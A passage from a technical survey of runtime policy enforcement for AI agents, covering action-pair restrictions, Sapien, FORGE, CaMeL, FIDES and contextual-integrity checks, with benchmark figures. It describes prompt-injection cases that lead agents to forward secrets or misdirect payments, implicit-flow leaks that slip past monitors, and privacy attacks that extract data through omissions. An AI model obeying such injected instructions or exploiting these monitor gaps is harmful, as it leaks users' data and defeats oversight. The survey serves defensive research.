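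- X covers every forbidden outcome.
- The gateway decides on one action at a time, even when several agents work in parallel.
- X stays the same throughout the session.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Muruaga tested it on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks, by assuming that the attacker had full control of the model and checking whether the gateway would refuse the attacker's call:

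| Restrictions | Data theft succeeds | Direct harm succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All listed pairs | 0% | 60.4% |
| One pair missing | 39.9% | 82.0% |

Leaving one pair off the list let through almost two fifths of the data thefts. Even with the full list, most of the direct attacks succeeded because they needed only a single permitted action, such as a payment to the wrong account. Stopping these attacks requires a condition on the action's arguments.

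The restrictions also depend on how the administrator sorts the tools. In tests on Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because the classifier had labelled two data-export tools as "write" instead of "send". With the correct label, an existing pair would have blocked them.

Prohibited pairs can also block ordinary work. An assistant that reads invoices and e-mails a summary to an outside accountant needs the same pair that a thief would use. Muruaga lets the person who starts a session lift the ban on a pair if the declared task requires both actions, but the theorem then no longer covers thefts that use that pair. On AgentDojo, the gateway stopped every attempt to send data or money out. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate for user tasks under attack by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person approving sensitive actions, and by 13.9 points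 when the gateway refused those actions outright. In a smaller comparison, Progent with hand-written policies also stopped every attack and left the agent about equally useful, so these results don't show that tracking pairs works better than careful rules on arguments.

An agent can steal data without performing any prohibited pair of actions. For example, it can read a confidential record, write it to a shared file and send that file through an internal channel. Muruaga's gateway catches this by prohibiting certain sequences of three or more actions. It doesn't catch an agent that reads the record in one session and sends it in another, because each session starts with an empty action history.

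*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) uses broader categories. It forbids a session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that can send data out or change something. Each of these properties stays with the session even after the agent gives up the permission that introduced it, and sub-agents inherit it. An agent can't clear these properties by requesting a new session, because a session begins only when the owner starts a task. But the design assumes that the agent's memory disappears when a session ends, and it can't track data once it passes to an unrelated party.

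### Whether a right can leak

An administrator who allows agents to create sub-agents and give them tools would want to know whether the bookkeeping agent could ever get `send_money`. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman showed that no general method can answer questions of this kind.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman modelled a system as a table of parties, objects and rights, and a set of commands that change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out elementary steps that add or delete a right or create or destroy a party or object. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not already contain it. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every system and every starting table, whether a given right can leak.

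The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Rights in the table's cells stand for the symbols on the machine's tape, the commands carry out its moves, and creating a new party lengthens the tape. The commands leak the right exactly when the machine halts. A method for detecting leaks would therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing had shown is impossible.

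The theorem concerns arbitrary commands, but many practical systems are simpler. The question is decidable if nobody can create new parties or objects, or if each command performs only one elementary step. These restrictions are awkward for agents, which create sub-agents and give them tools in the same operation.

Attenuation avoids the problem in another way. If every delegation can only narrow a grant, and an enforcement point verifies each step, then no grant further down the chain can exceed the original. Wei and Xiong prove this one delegation at a time. The administrator can then rule out a leak by reading the original grant, without exploring every possible sequence of commands. For example, if that grant contains no right to pay, no sub-agent can obtain one from it.

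This result limits permissions but not authority, since the bookkeeping agent can still ask the assistant to pay.

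## Constraints that depend on the task and on earlier steps

The office assistant needs `list_transactions` and `send_money` to refund the person who sent money last week. Permitting both tools by name alone also lets a hijacked agent pay any amount to anyone. Restricting the recipient and amount would help, but nobody can write those restrictions in advance because both values are in a transaction history the agent has not yet read. The rule has to depend on the user's request and on what the agent has found since.

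### A policy for each task

Conseca, a framework that Tsai and Bagdasarian propose, has a language model write a new policy for every request. The model receives the request, the tools' documentation and any other information the developer has marked as trusted. For each tool, the policy specifies whether the agent may use it, what text patterns the arguments must match, and why, in plain English. Ordinary code then checks every call against these rules and gives the agent the reason when it refuses one.

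In one example, Alice asks the agent to respond to any urgent work e-mails. The policy lets it send mail from Alice to addresses at `work.com` with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbids it to delete anything. The model that wrote this policy never read the e-mails, so instructions planted in them cannot change the rules. The agent may still follow such an instruction, but the code that enforces the policy blocks any call outside it.

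This works only if the office can trust the user's request, the information marked as trusted, the model and code that write and enforce the policy, and the developer who connected them to the agent. If the company's address list is marked as trusted, the model that writes the policy can use it to limit the agent to one team's address instead of everyone at `work.com`. But an e-mail address can be long enough to contain an instruction, so an attacker who gets such an address onto the list may be able to influence the policy.

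Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that banned all changes. They also planted an e-mail asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorize mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably asked for it. This is a very small security test, with only one planted e-mail, but it shows that Conseca can allow a call in one task and block the same call in another.

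*ClawGuard* (2026) takes a similar approach and extends the generated rules to files and network addresses. Its prompt instructs the model to require the user's approval for any type of action that the task may not need, instead of allowing it.

Neither design solves the refund. The model writes the policy before anyone has looked at the transactions, so it cannot name the recipient.

### Rules over a sequence of calls

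*Sapien*, by a team that includes both of Conseca's authors, describes a policy language that can refer to earlier results. A model still writes the policy from the user's request and the tool documentation, but the policy is now a regular expression over tool calls. Regular expressions normally match strings of characters; here, they specify which sequences of calls the agent may make. For example, `read_inbox . send_email` means reading the inbox and then sending one e-mail. A plus sign offers a choice between two calls, an asterisk allows any number of repetitions, and `||` joins two subtasks whose steps the agent may interleave.

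A policy for the refund could read:

```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_us),
           amount=PREDICATE(amount_received))

def paid_us(account):
    return account in [t.sender for t in last_week(history.result)]

def amount_received(amount):
    return amount in [t.amount for t in last_week(history.result)]
```

The label `@history` stores the first call and its result under that name. The two predicates are Python functions that check the proposed arguments against it, and `last_week` is a helper that keeps only last week's incoming payments. Suppose the history shows one such payment, $80 from `acct-4471`. In the second run below, an injected instruction has hijacked the agent:

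| Run | Proposed call | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | `list_transactions()` | Allow | The policy starts with this call |
| Honest | `send_money("acct-4471", 80)` | Allow | Both arguments match the stored history |
| Hijacked | `list_transactions()` | Allow | The policy starts with this call |
| Hijacked | `send_money("acct-9902", 150)` | Deny | `acct-9902` sent nothing last week |

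After the denial, the agent can still pay the correct refund. After that, the policy permits nothing more, so the agent cannot pay the same refund twice. It also cannot pay anyone before it has read the history.

The policy still doesn't check that the recipient and the amount come from the same transaction, because each predicate receives only one argument. An attacker who sent the office $1 last week could receive the $80 that a customer had sent. A stricter `paid_us` could refuse refunds whenever last week's history has more than one sender, but this would also block many legitimate ones.

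Sapien enforces a policy by compiling it into a finite automaton, a set of states linked by the calls that lead from one to the next. The refund has three states: before the history call, after it and after the payment. Larger policies are harder to follow because a call can fit in more than one place. Suppose the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and both subtasks begin with an unrestricted search of the inbox. When the agent searches for "Bob", the search could belong to either subtask, so the engine keeps both possibilities, each with its own stored results. After the agent searches for "Acme", one version assigns the Acme results to the invoice and the Bob results to the question, and the other swaps them. The agent then forwards message 9. The predicate for forwarding requires the message to be an Acme invoice from the results stored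 for that subtask, and only one version satisfies it, so the engine discards the other. It denies a call only if no remaining version permits it.

Some requests do not reveal the steps at all. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", the first policy can only allow the agent to fetch that page:

```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

`defer` leaves part of the policy unwritten until the page arrives. The engine then passes the page's text to the policy-writing model, which completes the policy with rules for the listed tasks. This lets outside text shape the policy, which Conseca is designed to avoid. Sapien's justification is that the user delegated the instructions to that page, so its text should be treated as if it had been in the request. Without `defer`, the policy would have to permit every tool after the fetch. But anyone who can edit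 the list can also use it to grant themselves permissions.

Python can't check some other conditions. If the user asks the agent to e-mail Alice a summary of `notes.md`, a predicate can ask a second model a yes/no question about whether the e-mail faithfully summarizes the document. The second model sees only those two texts. An injection in the document might cause it to answer yes wrongly, but the other rules would still allow only one e-mail, and only to Alice.

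### Assuming the agent is already hijacked

An ordinary attack test measures the model and the policy together. If the model ignores an injection, the test reveals nothing about whether the policy would have stopped it. Sapien's developers therefore assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They assumed that the first policy was written properly, but that every yes/no check passed and that any hole filled from text the attacker could influence permitted everything. They then classified each attack in up to four steps:

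1. If the policy completely forbids a tool that the attack needs, the attack fails.
2. If the policy permits the benchmark's own example of the attack, the attack succeeds. Only AgentDojo has such examples.
3. Another model, given the policy and the goal, searches for a sequence that works. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
4. The researchers decide the remaining cases by hand.

For comparison, they had a model write a list of permitted tools for each task. The table shows the share of attacks ruled out:

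| Test | Attacks | List of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon subset, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks that use 32 applications. The researchers wrote its attacks to target tools and data the task already needed, so a list of allowed tools works badly against them. AgentDojo's attacks more often need a tool unrelated to the task, so a simple list already stops most of them. The Toolathlon figures are probably a better guide to how a defense would perform against a determined attacker. None of these figures is comparable with an attack success rate, which also reflects the model's own resistance.

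More than four fifths of the attacks that Sapien let through on each benchmark depended on meaning. For example, one Toolathlon attacker wants to change a rejection to "strong hire" in a summary of interview feedback. The agent has to write that file anyway, so the tool and file name are correct and only the content is wrong. On AgentDojo, 36% of the successful attacks had the same goal, which was to make the agent output a particular sentence and involved no tool call.

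Sapien had little effect on task success. On AgentDojo, the agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy. On the Toolathlon subset, they completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Blocked agents recovered much better on the longer Toolathlon tasks, where 84% of refusals led to a permitted action within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 17 of 54 refused calls were followed by a permitted one, often because the task required the refused payment or e-mail.

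The larger drawback is that tasks take longer. Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, which raised the average task time from 12 to 62 seconds without a policy to 66 to 144 seconds with one. On Toolathlon, the time rose from 548 to 679 seconds.

### Rules over a graph of events

Sapien's policies describe the order of calls in one task. When several agents work at once, the order can be misleading, because an agent may never have seen something that happened a moment earlier. FORGE, first called PCAS, records what each event could have depended on. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe how it builds a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to any later one that it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, the query language behind Rego. This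 one prevents an agent from leaking secrets after reading untrusted text:

```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". The second line is recursive. It defines an event as tainted if it depends on another tainted event. Suppose one agent reads a vendor's document and writes a note, and a second agent reads the note and proposes an e-mail to an outside address. The first line marks the document as tainted. The engine then applies the second line repeatedly, marking the note and then the e-mail. `HasSecret` spreads from sensitive files in the same way. If the e-mail has both marks, the last line blocks it. The engine always reaches an answer, because the graph is finite and Datalog can only derive finitely many facts from it.

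The graph is most useful when there are several agents. Within a single conversation, FORGE treats each output as dependent on every message the model received, so it marks everything the model writes as untrusted while an untrusted document is in the model's context.

FORGE can also require steps to happen in a particular order. In one case study, a coding agent may not publish its changes until a security scan has passed. A scan counts only for the edits it depends on, so the agent cannot run the scan first and make its edits afterwards. The guarantee that no denied action runs holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and the graph correctly records the relevant events and dependencies.

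Unlike Conseca and Sapien, FORGE uses a standing policy that somebody writes or translates before the agent starts. Palumbo and colleagues tested it on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One retail rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card in the customer's profile. The engine finds both in the results of earlier lookups. This rule and similar ones blocked 24 calls that would have sent refunds elsewhere.

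Averaged over the three models, task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The agents had the written policy in their prompts throughout, so the difference came from enforcing it. Most of the airline gain was on 33 task-model combinations in which FORGE blocked at least one call. Success rose from 38.6% to 69.7% on these and stayed at 84.8% on the others. GPT-5.2 gained the most, and Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

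An agent can violate a policy and still pass a τ²-bench task, because the benchmark mainly checks the final result. In 17 of the 1,368 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up product information before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those runs still received full marks.

The results on AgentDojo were less favourable. With GPT-4o as the agent, a policy that traced where each argument came from reduced attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks the agent solved when not under attack fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

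### A general definition

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, offer a definition that covers all of these rules. Each policy j is a function

πⱼ(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps taken so far, s\* is the action the agent proposes next, and Σ is a record shared by all of the organization's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that does not depend on P or Σ and always returns 0 or 1. The function must be deterministic so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision.

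One of their examples draws on the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems and intervene. For an agent that the organization has classed as high-risk:

π = 1 if s\* is an external action and P contains no human approval, and 0 otherwise

The agent can therefore draft an e-mail to a customer but cannot send it until somebody has given approval. But read literally, the rule accepts any approval on the path, so approval of the first e-mail would also cover the second. FORGE's airline rules have the same weakness, because they accept a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation. Its retail rules accept an earlier confirmation only if it matches the order and the proposed change.

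The probabilities are harder to use than the yes/no rules. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores as

v = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

which treats the policies as independent. Ten policies that each return 0.1 would give a combined score of about 0.65, enough to stop an action that none of them would have stopped alone. They concede that nobody yet has the data to turn such scores into true probabilities. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that sells a policy engine of this kind.

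### Vague requests and wrong policies

A policy generated from a request can only be as precise as the request. If the user writes "handle my inbox", Sapien permits almost anything one might do with an inbox. If the user writes "reply to Bob" and two people called Bob have sent messages, Sapien permits a reply to either, even if one is an attacker.

*Trident* (2026) sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" leaves nothing to it. A request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about a weekend buffet specifies the sender and subject but not the actions. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to look. For that kind of request, no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker added to the email.

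Trident is mainly intended for requests like the one about the buffet. Instead of letting the e-mail shape the rules, as Sapien's `defer` would, it uses templates that an administrator wrote beforehand. One template permits a single payment of at most $5,000 to account θ, where θ must come from the company's own vendor records. Before the agent reads anything, a model selects the templates for the task and writes a ceiling on what the task may involve. Software then checks, for every value that θ could take:

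A(R(θ)) ⊆ A(P_ceiling) ⊆ A(P_root)

Here A(P) is the set of calls that a policy P allows, not an agent's identity as in the general definition above. R(θ) is the completed template, and P_root is the organization's own policy, which no user can override. Ordinary code fills in θ after the agent looks up the vendor. An invoice with a false account number cannot redirect the payment, but it could still inflate the amount up to the cap or lead the agent to pay a different vendor on file. If the organization's policy allows a call but the task's rules don't, the user decides whether to allow it.

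Trident's other main defence is to limit how much information the planning model gets from untrusted text. On ReplanInject, a set of 45 such tasks created for the paper, agents completed 54% to 74% of tasks under attack, depending on the model, and no tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the doubtful calls. The researchers used older models because the newest ones resist the injections in these benchmarks.

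A clear request can still produce a wrong policy. Some of Sapien's policies were too broad. In one, the model misspelled a parameter's name, which left the real parameter unrestricted. Others were too narrow, such as one that required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". The recipient pattern in Conseca's example policy doesn't mark where the address must end, so it would also accept `bob@work.com.example.net`, which could belong to anyone. Conseca lets developers ask the user to approve each policy, but few users would notice a missing end marker.

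### What a monitor cannot enforce

Even a perfect policy cannot make the agent pay the refund. If an injected e-mail persuades the agent to give up, it makes no forbidden call, so there is nothing to block. Every system of this kind has this limit. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves it for monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule.

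Such a monitor sees one run, up to the present moment. Write ok(σ) if the run σ satisfies the policy. Schneider showed that the monitor can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions:

- The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- A violation is permanent: if ok(τ) is false, then ok(τσ) is false for every continuation σ.
- A violation shows up after finitely many steps: if ok(σ) is false, then ok is already false for some finite opening part of σ.

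Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. They require that something bad never happens, as in "The agent never pays an account that sent nothing last week." "The agent eventually pays the refund" is not a safety property, because it fails the second condition. When the agent has only read the transaction history, the refund is unpaid, but the next call could still pay it. A monitor that treated this as a violation would stop the agent before it could pay.

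Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it.

A monitor cannot guarantee a refund even if the rule sets a deadline. "The agent pays the refund within 24 hours" is a safety property, because after 24 hours anyone can see whether the agent has broken it. But the monitor cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot stop time from passing. If the deadline were ten tool calls instead, the monitor could prevent a violation by stopping the agent after nine, but the customer would still have no refund.

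Sapien and FORGE return an error instead of ending the run. This often helps an agent recover, but it doesn't let a monitor guarantee anything more. A monitor that could make its own calls could enforce some additional policies. For the refund, however, it would need to work out whom to pay and how much, which is the job the user gave the agent.

The first condition also excludes rules about information flow. Whether an e-mail reveals a secret depends partly on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different, and no single run shows that. A monitor can prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as forbidding all outside e-mail once the agent has read a secret file, but that also blocks messages that reveal nothing.

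## Constraints on where data may go

The office assistant needs permission to read files and send mail in order to e-mail a summary of a file, but with those two permissions it can also leak a confidential file. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document need not include permission to send it. Palumbo and colleagues tested a GPT-4.1-mini agent that could read classified files and send e-mail. A document from outside contained instructions to send secret merger plans to an external address, and the agent obeyed in all five trials, although its prompt forbade leaks. When FORGE enforced data-flow rules, the agent leaked nothing and still e-mailed an ordinary report in all five harmless trials.

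Information-flow control is more selective than blocking all outside mail once the agent has read a secret. It labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, and applies that label to anything computed from the data. Wei and Xiong trace the idea to the military classification rules of Bell and LaPadula and to Dorothy Denning's work in the 1970s.

### Calculating a label

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels with two parts: whether the data is trusted, and the set R of people who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and its readers are those who could read both:

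R_result = R₁ ∩ R₂

Suppose the assistant summarizes a supplier's public web page together with the office's confidential budget:

| Data | Trust | Allowed readers |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Budget | Trusted | Alice, Bob |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Everyone ∩ {Alice, Bob} = {Alice, Bob} |

Before the assistant sends the summary, the policy decision point checks that every recipient is in the last set. Bob may receive it. A message to Bob and Carol fails the check, even if the summary repeats only text from the web page.

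The check on recipients doesn't stop prompt injection by itself. A hijacked assistant could still send Bob a misleading summary, but it couldn't send the budget to the attacker. A second check allows consequential actions such as payments only if trusted data led to them. In tests on AgentDojo, a tool that sends data needs to pass only one of the two checks, so a user can have a confidential file sent to Carol if no untrusted text influenced the call.

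Some tools read and send data in one step. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it. If the monitor checks only the data the agent already has, it allows the call and gets the ledger's label after the email has been sent. The monitor has to calculate the label that the call would produce and check that label before the call runs.

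### CaMeL and FIDES

Like FORGE, a cautious labelling system treats a language model's output as dependent on everything in its context. One untrusted e-mail in that context then makes every later decision untrusted, so the agent can no longer pay a bill.

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. Both build on the dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. If the user wants three e-mails summarized and sent to Bob, the steps are:

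1. The planning model calls the mail tool. The harness stores the e-mails in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. A second, quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the variable and writes a summary into another variable.
3. The planner calls the sending tool with Bob as the recipient and the second variable as the message.

An injection in the e-mails can spoil the summary, but it cannot change the recipient, because the planner never reads it.

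CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan as a program before any data is read. An interpreter runs the program, tracks each value's label and checks each tool call. FIDES plans one step at a time. Its planner may open a variable if it needs the contents, but the whole conversation then takes on that variable's label. For a task such as "schedule a meeting if one of these e-mails asks for it", the planner can instead have the quarantined model answer yes or no. A one-bit answer is too small to carry an injected instruction, so a policy may accept it despite its untrusted source.

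Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, labels and checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In AgentDojo tests, attacks succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent and never against FIDES with its checks on. The count for FIDES excludes actions that the policies permitted and attacks that only altered text. The data fields that were marked as untrusted were also exactly those where AgentDojo places its attacks. An organization using FIDES would have to decide which fields to distrust without knowing where an attack will come from.

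### Later measurements

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with newer models. With its policy checks on, CaMeL solved 18 of 48 task runs with both GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5; with the checks off, it solved 32 and 34, respectively. No attack succeeded with the checks on, and only 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with them off. Fixing the plan in advance had already defeated most attacks, because in 97 of the 144 pairings of user task and attack, the attack needed a call that the user's task would never include. On this test, the policy checks therefore added little security and nearly halved the number of tasks solved.

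The same team built an agent, Randori, whose label checks are always on. It completed its task in 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks exploited the planner's ability to declare in advance that the plan will trust a particular piece of outside data. The user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The task success rates are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way because there were only 16 different tasks.

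Palumbo and colleagues also found that their GPT-4o agent solved only 33.2% of tasks across AgentDojo under a standard information-flow policy, just over half as many as under their policy that traces each argument's source.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to how the drawbacks of flow control are usually measured. An agent without flow control is safe only if a person approves each consequential call, so a fair comparison should count approvals. The team, which includes several of FIDES's designers, measured what share of AgentDojo tasks an agent using o3-mini could finish with no approvals. The basic agent finished 24.3%, the basic agent with labels 35.5% and FIDES 50.1%. Prudentia, a version of FIDES that takes the policies into account when planning, finished 59.1%. This measure seems better for an office that would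 otherwise require approvals, but not for one that would let the agent run unchecked.

### Contextual integrity

A set of allowed readers describes privacy only crudely, because it can't specify that a clinic may receive a patient's medical history for treatment but not for advertising. In Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. A norm has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (whom the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information may pass).

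Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, propose compiling such norms into a function, `check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels)`, that runs whenever data moves. Take the norm that a user's assistant may send the user's medical history to the user's clinic in order to arrange treatment:

| Parameter | In this norm | Where the check could find it |
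|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user's assistant | The agent's verified identity |
| Recipient | The user's clinic | The destination, looked up in a directory |
| Subject | The user | The data's label |
| Information type | Medical history | The data's label |
| Transmission principle | Only to arrange treatment | The task the user started |

The function for this norm might read:

```
def check_flow(sender, recipient, task, labels):
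    if labels.type == "medical history":
        return (sender == labels.subject.assistant
                and recipient in labels.subject.clinics
                and task == "arrange treatment")
    return False
```

If the assistant includes the same history in a restaurant booking, the recipient and the task are both wrong, so the function returns false.

Tran and colleagues would run these checks in the network. Each agent gets a sidecar, a separate program that all its messages and outside requests must pass through. A central server, which the agents can't reach, sends the rules to the sidecars. A sidecar can allow a message, remove part of it, block it or ask the user. It applies clear rules with ordinary code and sends doubtful cases to a separate model. Tran and colleagues present a design without test results, and they concede that an attacker who controls the context an agent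 supplies could mislead that model. The sidecar also can't control what the clinic does with the history after receiving it.

CSAgent applies contextual integrity more loosely. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that set when an agent may run a function, based on the user's intent and the state of the system. For example, a policy might require a path check before the agent deletes a file the user has named, or a backup before a general clean-up. A model drafts the policies during development, and developers can correct them. During use, a model identifies the user's intent, and an operating-system service checks the function call against the matching policy.

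CSAgent uses fixed policies because generated ones vary. When a model repeatedly wrote policies for the same AgentDojo functions, their average similarity was only 0.76 (1 means identical), even with the model's randomness set to zero. In tests on three benchmarks, CSAgent blocked more than 99.36% of attacks, reduced task success by 9.33% and added 6.83% to running time. These figures cover many kinds of harmful actions, so they don't show how well CSAgent enforces disclosure norms.

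### Whether assistants keep to the norms

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested how well defences stop an assistant from disclosing sensitive information. In one scenario, an assistant knows a man's mental-health diagnosis, and his ex-wife tries to get it. The strongest earlier defence was a prompt that required the model to verify who was asking and wait for the man's consent. With this prompt, the model leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items under older attacks, but 43.8% to 75.6% under three new ones.

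None of the new attacks used prompt injection. They presented the request as ordinary shared work, or separated it from where the answer would appear, so the model didn't recognize it as a request for private information and never began its checks. Another attack had the assistant clean up a list that mixed true and false records. Without writing out any facts, the assistant revealed which records were true by refusing to delete them.

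FlowSeal, the team's own defence, labels records by owner and intercepts every call that writes or shares data, whether or not the agent has identified a privacy risk. A separate model, which isn't given the conversation, then compares the protected records with the outgoing data. With FlowSeal, leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3% across eight attacks, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best prompt-based defence. In a trial with live Gmail and Notion accounts, the attack using omissions obtained 34.7% of the items from an agent with a prompt-based privacy checker and none from one with FlowSeal. The same researchers designed the new attacks and the defence, so other attackers may find gaps they did not look for.

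### Labels that spread

Labels only become stricter as data is combined. An assistant that reads one file open to Alice and Bob and another open to Bob and Carol can then write only to Bob. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that no further reading can lift such a block, so an agent that works for a long time may end up with no one it is allowed to write to.

One remedy is to drop the labels of inputs that the model didn't use. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate which inputs it used by examining its attention, the mechanism that moves information between parts of a text in a transformer. Their tool measures how strongly the output draws on each input, and has learned from annotated examples which of these measurements matter. When set to miss about 1% of the real flows, it removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the false ones, depending on the model. In a test with an agent, it removed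 about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack succeeded.

The 1% is an average over calls that resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker has good reason to write text that doesn't resemble them. The possible gain is also limited, since 86% to 88% of the inputs actually reached the output in the programs Xu and colleagues studied.

APPA has a temporary copy of the agent read the risky material. The copy takes on the strict label and may return only a value from a fixed list, so the original agent's label doesn't change. In tests on office tasks and a security benchmark, APPA agents completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in the 1,320 protected runs. But a hijacked copy can still return a false value from the list.

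### Who may remove a label

Sometimes a person or program must deliberately relax a label. Endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted, and declassification lets more people read a secret. If a harmless e-mail contains ten errands, a Prudentia user can endorse the e-mail once instead of approving ten calls. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out of Prudentia because they judged that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation, so the user has to approve each disclosure. In APPA, likewise, an approval applies to one exact call and doesn't change the data's label. Randori lets the planning model endorse data, but only before the model has read anything from outside.

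Limiting an answer to yes or no doesn't determine who has the authority to give it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of the question "is this draft approved for external release?" The answer is a single bit, too short to hold an injected instruction, but it can cause a confidential document to be released. FIDES's rule about short answers is reasonable for checking whether an e-mail mentions a meeting, but a release decision has to come from someone entitled to make it.

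### What a choice gives away

An assistant that reads a diagnosis and then books a cancer specialist has revealed something about the diagnosis, even if the booking contains only a name and a time. FIDES doesn't prevent this, because it controls secrets copied into a call but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues argue that closing this gap would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after the agent has read a secret.

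CaMeL does track some of these choices, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. The following program, in which only `balance` is secret, shows how it arises:

```
small = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: small = False
if small: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "hello")
```

With a balance of 50,000, the third line sets `small` to false and labels it secret. The fourth line then does nothing, so `rich` is still true and still labelled public. The last line depends only on a public value, so CaMeL allows the e-mail. With a balance of 500, `rich` becomes false and no e-mail goes out. The outsider learns which side of 10,000 the balance is on, although the message contained no secret value. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s.

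Garby and colleagues wrote Randori in LLMbda, a small programming language that rules out such leaks. They have a computer-checked proof that secrets cannot affect public results in any LLMbda program, except through whether the program finishes. The proof assumes that the data is labelled correctly.

### Norms on which people disagree

Labels can settle some disagreements about who may see data. If Alice allows five people to read her report and Bob allows two of them to read his, a summary of both goes only to those two. Disagreements are harder to settle when one fact concerns several people. A father's hereditary illness is part of his medical history but also bears on his daughter's health, and the two may disagree about whether her doctor should know. FlowSeal would leave the decision to whoever its labels name as the owner. Tran and colleagues leave open how an organization should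 define such policies. `check_flow` can enforce the father's norm or the daughter's, but someone must choose between them before the assistant answers the doctor.

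## Binding permissions to a purpose

Purpose binding makes a permission valid only for a stated purpose. The clinic's rule in `check_flow` releases a medical history only if the task is "arrange treatment", but the function accepts the task's name without checking it. To enforce purpose binding, a system must define which purposes include others and who may claim each one, and check whether an action serves the purpose claimed for it.

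### Purposes attached to data

Database researchers worked on the first two problems long before there were agents. Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, arrange an organization's purposes in a tree, with general purposes above the more specific ones they include. Their example is a company that sells to consumers:

```
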